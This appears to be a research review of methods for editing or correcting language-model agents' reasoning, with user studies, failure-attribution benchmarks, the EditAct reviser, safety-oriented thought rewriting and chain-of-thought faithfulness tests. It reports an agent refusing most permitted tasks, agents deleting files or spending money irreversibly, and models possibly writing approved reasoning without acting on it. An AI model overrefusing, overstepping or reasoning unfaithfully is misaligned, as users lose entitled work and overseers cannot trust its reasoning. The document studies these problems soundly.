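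Verma and colleagues also found that the command right after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. An operator who corrected such an agent's thoughts would often see no benefit, because the game would reject the command that followed.

But these tests measured only whether a model needs informative thoughts to win. None of them edited a thought during a run, and an agent may follow an edited thought even if it could win without informative ones.

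In more direct tests in *ReflAct* and by Mouseli and Moayedi, changing a thought often changed what the agent was likely to do. Given these results, the critique is good reason to doubt that ReAct's thoughts made it good at ALFWorld, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that editing thoughts can steer an agent.

### Tools that let people edit reasoning

Several groups have since built tools for making such edits, and some have tested them with people. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that send each other written messages. A user can rewind the team to an earlier message, rewrite that message and let the agents continue. An agent's private thoughts are only log entries, but its messages function as thoughts for the team. For example, an orchestrator agent writes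 instructions that another agent follows when searching the web.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which shows the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 as a tree. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of it before the model answers. Hippo also pauses to ask a question when the user's circumstances might matter, such as their budget for a trip.

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that draws the reasoning of Llama-2-70B as a graph. A user can delete a step and everything that follows from it, or attach a new step from which the model continues. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that adds a browser page to agents that normally run in a text terminal, such as Claude Code. The agent submits its plan and waits while the user edits it.

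| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Measured result | Self-reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epperson and colleagues, first part | 6 | Find the errors in two failed runs | The same tool without rewinding | Equally good descriptions of the errors | 5 of 6 preferred the full tool |
| Epperson and colleagues, second part | 8 | Steer a failed run to the right answer | None | 2 of 8 succeeded | Rewinding rated 4.9 out of 5 |
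| Pang and colleagues | 16 | Get advice on an ethical dilemma | The same reasoning as editable plain text | None | Control rated 5.75 out of 7, against 4.19 |
| Pather and colleagues | 24 | Solve maths, general-knowledge and planning problems | Reasoning that users could read or regenerate but not edit | 92–94% correct, against 68–80% | Trust rated 4.6 out of 5, against 2.8 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | None | Three demonstrations | None | None | None |

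In one demonstration by Zhuang and colleagues, Claude Code planned how to train an image classifier, and the user added instructions to the plan to save the model every ten rounds of training and to keep the graphics processor more than 90% busy. The agent then carried out the edited plan. This shows that an agent can take on new instructions through its plan. It doesn't test whether people can find and correct a mistake, because both edits added requirements that the agent had no way of knowing. Zhuang and colleagues say that their demonstrations are not a controlled user study.

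### Whether people find the faulty step

The runs in Epperson and colleagues' study used two questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. One asked how many at-bats the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The team of five agents exchanged 71 messages on this question and 90 on the other, and got both wrong. Each log was between 6,000 and 7,500 words.

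Six graduate students and research scientists at Microsoft had 15 minutes for each log. With the full tool, they spent about ten of those minutes reading before their first edit. Reading a whole log in that time would require a speed of more than 600 words a minute, so they probably skimmed or read only part of it.

The participants still produced useful diagnoses. On the baseball question, they reported that the web agent had misread the table of statistics, that the orchestrator's instructions were too vague, and that the agents tended to fall back on a famous player from the team. Their descriptions were just as good with the version that couldn't rewind, so the ability to edit didn't help them find errors in the time they had. This is weak evidence, because the study had only six people and no planted errors to check their answers against. Epperson and colleagues suggest automatic error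 detection to shorten the search.

People may not look for errors unless something prompts them. Of the 16 participants in Pang and colleagues' study, 11 said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning. In the plain-text version, which they could also edit, only four typed anything of their own. One participant knew she could edit the text but said, "I don't know where to start." Another made no changes because the reasoning seemed sensible.

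Hippo's questions changed this, and every participant answered some of them. But most of the questions were about facts and preferences that only the user could supply, and answering those is easier than noticing a mistake. The questions also didn't always come at a useful point. A neuroscientist who used Hippo for his own research said it had stopped to ask him about something that didn't puzzle him.

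Finding the error was probably easier in Pather and colleagues' study. In their example, Llama-2-70B had to count the legs of a farmer's cows and chickens. It reached the right total of 98 in seven short steps, then added two more for the farmer. The participant noticed the mistake at once. Pather and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts might miss errors that are subtler or that take specialist knowledge to spot.

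### Whether they repair it

Pather and colleagues report the most success. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy was 74.8% in the group that could only read or regenerate the reasoning and 91.7% in the group that could edit it. If the two groups started with similar reasoning, editing removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 71% for general-knowledge questions and 75% for planning problems.

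These figures need more support before anyone relies on them. The paper includes no significance tests and doesn't say how many problems each participant attempted. Pather and colleagues say they used the official test set of 1,319 problems for maths. At the reported average of 285 seconds per problem, going through that set once would take more than 100 hours. The reference list also credits at least one well-known paper to people who didn't write it.

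Even if the figures are right, they may measure how well the participants could solve the problems themselves. The participants came from computer science and related fields, and many of the problems were school arithmetic. In the farmer example, the participant deleted the last two steps and accepted the total of 98 that was left. The model didn't write anything after the edit, so this correction didn't test whether a model follows edited reasoning. A fairer comparison would let people in the other group enter their own answers.

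Epperson and colleagues' participants had to get the agents to produce the right answer, so they couldn't finish the task that way. Eight new participants each had 30 minutes and a list of the errors the first group had found. They made 24 edits, and two participants succeeded. There was no control group, but the agent team consistently failed these questions when left alone, so the edits probably helped in those two cases. With only eight participants, the true success rate could be from about 3% to 65%.

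More than half of the edits made an instruction more specific, which seems sensible when the instruction was too vague. Some of these edits failed because participants asked the web agent to do several tasks, such as visiting three websites before it replied, when it could handle only one at a time. These participants had correctly diagnosed the problem, but they didn't know what kind of instruction the agent could follow.

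In other cases, the agents behaved much as before. After several attempts, one participant added a sentence in capital letters telling the agent not to summarise the whole page. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a model may be influenced more by the earlier messages in a long conversation than by a later, edited one.

Both successful participants edited messages near the start. One told the agents to find the answer with code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort the table first. An early edit has less unedited text to outweigh and can change more of what follows, but two successes aren't enough to show that this is why the edits worked.

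Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had worked, because the agents could behave differently on each run. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times. But participants had half an hour and the tool replays long conversations, so they could hardly do this for more than one or two ideas.

### What it costs in time

Yao and colleagues compare editing two thoughts with typing tens of commands, but they leave out the time spent reading. Their operator had to follow the run closely enough to recognise a false sentence at step 17, and to know enough about the game to write useful hints. In Epperson and colleagues' first study, reading took up two-thirds of the session.

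Some of that reading may be useful later, because a developer who learns that her orchestrator gives vague instructions can fix its prompt for every future question. Someone who only wants to know how many at-bats a baseball player had would probably do better to look it up herself.

Only Pather and colleagues directly compared times. Participants who could edit took an average of 285 seconds per problem, while those who had to regenerate the whole solution took 410. Editing was slower on problems the model solved correctly at the first attempt, because people spent time checking reasoning that didn't need it, and much faster on the others. Editing would therefore save less time with a more accurate model.

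Pang and colleagues tested an early version of Hippo that stopped at every part of the tree for the user to confirm, and users soon tired of this. The researchers then limited the pauses to parts where the user might have something to add and filtered out repeated questions. Even so, one participant said that a model that had to check with him so often seemed "not that good".

AgentClick saves some of this effort by storing corrections. When a user changes a draft and gives a reason, the tool writes the reason to a file that the agent reads in later sessions. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in one email, and the agent used the same style in the next. Much more reading can be worthwhile if the user has to make a correction only once instead of in every run.

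If the agent has already acted, correcting its reasoning may not be enough. AGDebugger can return the web agent to the page it was viewing, but it can't recall an email an agent has sent. Reviewing a plan before the agent starts avoids this problem, though the user has to judge the plan without seeing any of its results.

### Misplaced trust and harmful edits

People tend to feel better about an answer after working on the reasoning behind it, whether or not the answer has improved. In Pang and colleagues' study, participants were more confident in their decisions with Hippo than with plain text (6.06 against 5.06 out of 7). The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and with nine ratings compared, one such result could easily be chance. The dilemmas had no right answer, so nobody could tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

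After using Hippo, seven of the 16 participants felt less cautious about the model's answer and seven felt more cautious. One of the less cautious participants said she trusted the answer to reflect her feedback. She had some reason to, since participants saw details they had supplied appear in the answers, but Pang and colleagues didn't test systematically whether edits changed the answer. Hippo links passages in the reasoning and the answer that have similar meanings, which doesn't show that one led to the other. A user could see her edit linked to a sentence that the model would have written anyway. Pang and colleagues warn that people might steer a model towards a harmful answer and become more confident in it.

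In Epperson and colleagues' study, participants rated the rewinding feature 4.9 out of 5, although six of the eight never got the right answer. They may have valued what they learned about the agents, which many said was useful. But a developer who relied on the ratings alone would think the tool was much better at correcting agents than it was.

Pather and colleagues' participants reported more trust when they could edit, and their answers were also more often right, so some of that trust was probably deserved. The researchers didn't compare people's trust in right and wrong answers, so they couldn't tell whether any of it was misplaced. They suggest that a user could guide the model to a wrong answer she already believed.

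None of these studies gave people correct reasoning and counted how often they made it worse, so that rate is harder to estimate. The web agent that received three tasks at once shows that a sensible edit can require something an agent can't do, but the agent's original instructions hadn't worked either.

A simple calculation shows why this number matters. Suppose that a share q of an agent's runs would go wrong, that the operator repairs a wrong run with probability f, and that she spoils a right one with probability s. Her edits then change the success rate by

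q·f − (1 − q)·s

Pather and colleagues' figures imply a repair rate for maths of roughly two-thirds of the agent's wrong runs. At that rate, if the agent is right 75% of the time, an operator fixes more runs than she spoils as long as she spoils fewer than 22% of the correct ones. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 3.5%, or about one correct run in 28. As agents become more reliable, an operator therefore has more reason to leave their reasoning alone unless she has information they lack, such as her own budget or what she saw on the previous page.

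## Benchmark experiments with models that revise an agent's steps

Pather and colleagues' participants had only a handful of short steps to check, but agents now often take dozens. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. The agent took an average of 56 steps per question. At half a minute per step, a person would need nearly 600 hours to check one pass through the benchmark, and the agent would have to wait before every action. Researchers have therefore started using a second model, instead of a human operator, to find the faulty step and write a better one.

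### Finding the faulty step

In 2025, language models were bad at finding the step that needed revising. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by 127 teams of agents. Each failure is labelled with its *decisive error*, the earliest step where a correct replacement would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

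GPT-4o then looked for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the responsible agent (53.5% correct on average), while reading step by step worked best for naming the exact step, though it was right only 14.2% of the time.

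The methods did worse on long logs. On logs from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents, the best method found the labeled step 8.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. For runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy. But an operator may not need the exact step. When GPT-4o read the whole Magentic-One log, its answer was within five steps of the labeled one 43% of the time, which would save the operator a lot of reading.

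Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to faulty labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts within one run, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Numbering the steps in the prompt and adding the annotators' guidance also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 24%.

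Results improved somewhat in 2026. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When cases, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. *StepFinder* (2026) reports better results on the same benchmark with a trained method. This method uses a language model only to encode the text of each step, so it needs much less computation.

Planting errors in agent runs avoids disputes over how to label them. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew where the fault was. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that could reveal the label. On another benchmark, with both planted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall,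 doing better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. A good score on planted errors may therefore not mean a method can find the mistakes agents make on their own.

### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, tests each diagnosis, so it doesn't need labels. They adapted AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues had given to people, so that a model could use it alone. GPT-4o splits a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, it names a suspect step and rewrites either the plan or one of the orchestrator's instructions to another agent. The agents then run three times from each edited message.

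| Task set | Attempts edited | Success after the edit | Diagnosis confirmed | Diagnosis refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school maths) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

Ma and colleagues counted a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two replays but made little or no progress. In one refuted case, GPT-4o had concluded that the web agent couldn't find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. The agent followed the edited instruction to open the file, but the team still failed. A person reading only the log might have accepted GPT-4o's diagnosis.

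Many results were inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the edit. In one case, the edited instruction told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. People using AGDebugger had also asked agents to do things they couldn't do. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent a command for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

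Ma and colleagues tried correcting runs at the end, either by having the model criticise and revise its final answer or by passing the criticism to the agents for one more round of work. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. Ma and colleagues think the stretch between the original mistake and the final answer is often too long and confused for late advice to help. This fits what happened with Epperson and colleagues' participants, whose two successful edits were both near the start.

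Ma and colleagues compared each edited run with the original failure, which doesn't show how many of DoVer's successes came from the edits, because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens in the simulated back office of an online shop. They went back to a random step in each of 62 failed runs, let the agent repeat its own action and had it continue. It succeeded 27.7% of the time, about the same as DoVer's success rate on the easier GAIA questions. The rate depends heavily on the task. Canale and Soulis cite another study in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures.

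A replay also has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that DoVer and several similar methods don't report measuring whether their replays do. Canale and Soulis checked this by repeating every recorded action and confirming that each observation matched the original. This is feasible in a simulation but not on the live web, where pages change. *CausalFlow* (2026) replays maths and programming tasks, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict how the edited run would have ended, so the reliability of that test depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

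With these checks in place, models were much better at repairing runs than one would expect from their scores for naming a step. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full log of each failure and let them replace one action. The same agent then continued from the replacement five times. The score was the agent's success rate in these runs minus its success rate when it repeated its original action at that step. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a gain of 51.3 percentage points, though no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. The failures came from small models in one artificial environment, so the size of the gain may not hold elsewhere.

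Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. A supervisor could replace one action in each run, without knowing how the run would end. The supervisors intervened in nearly all of the 62 failing runs, and the best of them raised the success rate on those runs by 45.5 points. They also intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, with no measurable harm. The user studies did not measure how often interventions spoil successful runs. The rate here is probably lower than it would be in practice, because Canale and Soulis had chosen successful runs that still succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, which made them hard to spoil.

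One supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, gained 45.2 points when it could see the whole failed run but only 30.6 when it worked live. Most of its live corrections had the agent read a document or an order early in the run. The agent still had to make the later decision itself, and could make the same mistake again.

### EditAct

Canale and Soulis deliberately removed free text from the replacement actions, so a correction couldn't include a plan. Sun and colleagues' method, EditAct, replaces the agent's reasoning along with its action. At each step, the agent proposes some reasoning r̂ and an action â. Before the action runs, a second model, which they call an Agent-Editing World Model, gives the pair one of three labels:

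- *critical*, if the step fills an important gap, such as obtaining necessary evidence or making a required change
- *exploratory*, if it reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible idea
- *noisy*, if it promises little progress, repeats earlier work, breaks a constraint or goes in the wrong direction

If the second model labels the step critical or exploratory, the agent carries out its own step (r̂, â). If the second model labels it noisy, it writes new reasoning r̃ and a new action ã, which replace the whole step. The agent's history then contains only the pair that was used and the real observation that followed.

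In one run, the agent had to start a server on port 5328. The server's log showed that it had started, but the port was missing from a list of open connections, so the agent's next step was to inspect the server's process. The reviser replaced that step with the thought that the port might be on a separate list for IPv6, the newer internet address system, and a command to check that list. The port was there. Without the edit, the agent might have kept debugging a server that was working.

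Discarding the noisy thought should also make reversion less likely. Sun and colleagues argue that agents fail on long tasks partly because unsupported assumptions stay in the history and shape later decisions. EditAct keeps such an assumption out of the history if the judge catches it at once.

Sun and colleagues trained the judge on successful runs by two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each step after seeing how the run turned out, and the judge learned to predict the label from the information available to the agent before it acted. To create revision examples, the smaller model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B proposed steps, an early version of the judge picked out the noisy ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote replacements. The researchers ran each replacement and kept only those that led to progress. Training used about 52 billion tokens of text, followed by 120,000 selected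 examples, half for judging and half for revising.

On 3,000 test decisions, the finished judge caught 82% of the noisy steps, and 80% of the steps it called noisy were labeled noisy. Its macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, was 70.5, versus 59.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the five other models. But the test labels also came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with hindsight, and were reviewed by GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the judge's lead may come from having learned how DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels steps.

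Sun and colleagues tested EditAct on six benchmarks. BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA require web research, Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has problems in existing software, and Doc2Repo and NL2Repo require building software from scratch. The researchers compared EditAct with two other methods. One made three attempts at each step and the other made three attempts at the whole task, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro picking the best attempt in both cases.

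| Agent | Average score alone | Better of the two best-of-three methods | With EditAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 48.8 |

EditAct had the highest score on every benchmark with every agent. For the smaller agents, however, much of the gain may come from having a larger model do part of the work. The reviser is a trained version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the 4B agent with EditAct scored about as well as the unedited 35B model did alone (41.8 against 42.2). The edits were also frequent. With the 35B agent, the judge labeled 65% of steps noisy on BrowseComp, so the reviser wrote about two thirds of the steps there and came close to controlling the agent. The share was 34% on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Doc2Repo.

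The gains shrank as the agents improved, from 13.3 points for the smallest agent to 6.6 for the largest. EditAct raised the BrowseComp score of Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger agent, from 44.1 to 52.7, but its gains on terminal and software tasks were limited. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reviser was too weak to help this agent much. A reviser also has fewer mistakes to fix when the agent is stronger.

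### How much the new thought contributes

Sun and colleagues ran several variants of EditAct with the 35B agent on three of the benchmarks. The results give a rough idea of what the thought adds to the action.

| Variant | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| New reasoning, original action | 41.8 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| Original reasoning, new action | 45.8 | 39.7 | 45.9 |
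| New reasoning and new action (EditAct) | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Reviser's reasoning as a hint | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Agent resamples the noisy step | 36.2 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Reviser edits at random steps | 44.1 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| Untrained 35B model as judge and reviser | 39.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and reviser | 47.4 | 45.7 | 46.3 |

Changing only the reasoning added 0.9, 3.7 and 4.1 points. In this variant, the agent's original action still ran, so the new thought could affect only later steps. The gains on the last two benchmarks suggest that correcting a thought can help even when it's too late to change the next action. The gain was negligible on BrowseComp, which has by far the most tasks, perhaps because a misguided search there wastes the step regardless of the reasoning that accompanies it.

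New reasoning helped more when the action changed too, raising the scores by a further 2.3, 8.6 and 3.0 points over a new action alone. If only the action changes, it doesn't fit the reasoning before it, and the agent may return to its old plan in the next step. New reasoning explains the change and lets the agent continue from it. The differences on the two smaller benchmarks are uncertain, though, because solving just one more task in all three runs raises the average Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by 1.1 points, and Doc2Repo has only 50 tasks.

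When an operator edits an agent's thought, the agent continues from the new text and chooses its own action. None of these variants does exactly that, though the hint comes closest. The agent received the reviser's reasoning and generated its step again, but this added only 0.9, 2.2 and 0.4 points. The agent may have given the hint little weight, or accepted it and still chosen a poor action. It also received the reasoning as outside advice, which might affect it less than the same words in its own reasoning chain. A variant that put the new reasoning in the agent's own chain and let it choose a new action would separate these possibilities.

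Resampling a thought was less effective than replacing it with a better one, and it lowered the BrowseComp score by 4.7 points. The agent generated its second attempt from the same history, with the same mistaken assumptions, so that attempt was unlikely to be better.

Choosing the right steps to edit helped. When the reviser edited the same number of steps at random, scores were 4.0, 7.5 and 5.0 points lower than with EditAct. Random edits still gave higher scores than no edits, which suggests that the reviser's steps were better than the agent's on average.

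When an untrained copy of the agent judged and revised the agent's steps, the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score fell by 6.4 points. The trained reviser started as the same model, so training accounts for the difference. Without special training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did nearly as well as the trained reviser, which had learned from replacements that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote. A developer with access to a much stronger model may be able to skip the training, but would have to run that model at every step.

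### Rewriting risky thoughts

EditAct tries to make an agent more successful, whereas Jiang, Pan and Yang (2025) use thought edits to make agents safer. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, they argue that a small deviation in an agent's thought can lead to an irreversible accident. For example, an agent may delete files or spend money while carrying out a harmless instruction. In slides about the work, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues say that blocking the final action comes too late and that ending the task is too crude.

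*Think Twice Before You Act* describes Thought-Aligner, a small model that reads each of an agent's thoughts before the agent acts. If a thought is unsafe, Thought-Aligner corrects it and feeds the correction back to the agent, which is otherwise unchanged. The agent then chooses its action again. This method edits the thought itself and, unlike Hu and Clune's Precrime Intervention, lets the agent continue the task.

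*MirrorGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. One of the correctors it tests is instructed to repeat a thought word for word if it is already safe and sensible. Most thoughts in ordinary use are probably harmless, so a corrector that kept rewriting them would have many chances to spoil a good run.

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and usefulness for their own thought-rewriting module. They wrote matched versions of each task with the same tools and workflow. In one version, the request looks risky but the agent has permission. In another, it looks routine but involves a forbidden action. An agent that reacts only to alarming words will refuse the first and carry out the second. GPT-5.5 blocked the forbidden action in 99.5% of the routine-looking tasks but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones.

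Their module rewrites the agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the run has revealed about permissions. It raised the completion rate for permitted tasks in all ten combinations of models and agent software, by an average of 18.2 percentage points. The rate of blocking forbidden actions also rose by 5.4 points on average, though it fell in two of the ten. More caution alone couldn't have produced both average gains. The module left the agent itself unchanged, so the rewritten reasoning must have changed its behaviour.

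Automatic judges scored usefulness and safety from 0 to 3 after reading the whole run, and a score of 2 or more counted as a pass. People who checked a sample gave scores within one point of the judges' in 91.0% of comparisons for usefulness and 96.7% for safety, but a one-point difference can change a pass to a fail. The tools were simulated, so the results don't show how the module would handle real accounts and files.

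### Corrected runs as training data

A reviser adds computation at every step the agent takes. Sun and colleagues tried to train the agent to keep the reviser's benefits when working alone. They ran the 35B agent with EditAct, kept the runs that passed their checks for success and quality, and trained the agent on those runs, including the reviser's steps. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same number of verified runs that the agent had completed without help.

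| Agent | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| Trained on its own runs | 43.2 | 40.8 | 46.1 |
| Trained on corrected runs | 45.4 | 43.4 | 48.6 |
| Untrained, with the reviser | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

Training on corrected runs kept a little over half of the reviser's benefit on the first two benchmarks and nearly all of it on Doc2Repo. Much of this improvement came from the agent's own successful runs, and the corrections added 2.2 to 2.6 points. On BrowseComp, the agent trained on corrected runs needed 39 steps per question instead of 56.

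Unlike HG-DAgger's training data, EditAct's corrections include the reasoning for each new action, so the agent can learn when the action is appropriate. However, because EditAct discards noisy thoughts, the agent mostly learns to avoid them and gets little practice in recovering, which Hu and Clune's early agent also lacked. The judge misses some noisy steps, so the data may still include a few examples of recovery.

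Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, use corrections to make language models' reasoning safer. They found that unsafe reasoning often follows a step in which the model starts to go along with a harmful request, and that a few critical steps can turn the reasoning towards safety. Their method replaces the compliant steps with these safer ones, then uses pairs of unsafe and corrected reasoning to train the model to prefer the corrected version.

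The paper reports that its training method reduced harmfulness by more than 30% relative to other training methods, with no loss of performance on reasoning tasks. A 30% relative reduction would take a rate of harmful outputs from 10% to 7%. Safety improved in both the reasoning and the final answers, so the training changed more than the reasoning text. This matters for training on edited thoughts because a model could learn to write the approved reasoning without changing what it does.

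## Controlled edits to the reasoning of language models

Researchers can most easily test whether a model acts on its reasoning by using written questions, where the final answer takes the place of the action. They can restart the model many times from the same half-finished reasoning, change one sentence, and compare the answers, without having to restore a web page or reset a robot between runs.

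### Cutting reasoning short and planting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a 175-billion-parameter model, trained as an assistant, reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning chains averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the answer was the same as with the full chain, the removed sentences had not affected it.

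In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues made the cut or planted the mistake.

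| Question set | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the school science questions, the model could answer without reasoning, and editing its reasoning rarely changed the answer. More surprisingly, answers to the logic questions depended on the reasoning fairly often, even though it barely improved accuracy. An operator therefore can't predict how well edits will work from how much reasoning improves accuracy.

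On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model depends on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it. If so, editing the reasoning on any fixed task will tend to have less effect as models improve, though it may still have more effect on harder tasks.

Cutting has one advantage over planting a mistake, because it adds no text. *LIFT* (2025) uses it for this reason, noting that an unnatural inserted step could disturb the later steps and the answer. It measures the influence of everything from step i onward as

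log p(answer | question, full chain) − log p(answer | question, steps 1 to i − 1)

A large value means the later steps made the answer much more likely. But the operator wants to know whether the model would follow a new sentence, which a cut can't show.

The effect of an edit also depends on its position. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions and removes everything after them. It describes a "reasoning horizon", the position where a step has its greatest influence on the answer.

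### How reasoning models handle a planted error

Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought and often check their earlier steps, so they have more chances to undo an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped each model 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through its own reasoning, made an edit, and sampled eight continuations. They counted the model as recovered if at least five of the eight led to the right answer.

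There were seven kinds of edit. Two kept the reasoning correct, by adding a step from another model or by paraphrasing everything written so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

The models recovered from nearly all of these edits, though the smallest model did less well. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with some of the models' own reasoning between the steps. Early edits did more damage than late ones.

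Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The models also questioned correct text. One model, after another model's correct step appeared in its reasoning, wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", explained why, and carried on.

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, so each model could usually get back to the right answer on its own. An operator is more likely to intervene when the model is wrong, or when she knows something it can't check. The same tendency to doubt new text could then lead the model to reject her correction, but the experiment didn't include such cases.

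Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although it seems the most harmless edit. It removed many of the models' expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22% to 62% less reasoning, while the other two wrote more than three times as much. An operator who tidies an agent's reasoning without changing its meaning may therefore make the agent less careful.

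Other edits made the reasoning longer. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened it by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. Experimenters can easily miss this increase if they look only at final answers.

Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. When the edit was the start of unrelated reasoning at the 10% mark, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step, it added less than one point, perhaps because the models recovered from wrong steps anyway.

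Recovery depended more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the one that had started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued an edited chain from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model recovered on 67% when it continued one from QwQ-32B.

A correct final answer doesn't show that a model corrected an error in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error written by GPT-5, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning for each problem, and checked the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer separately. On school word problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the error in their reasoning less than 6% of the time, while Qwen3-4B did so 42.7% of the time. On harder mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's rate was 81.9%. Model families can therefore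 differ greatly in how often they openly undo an edit.

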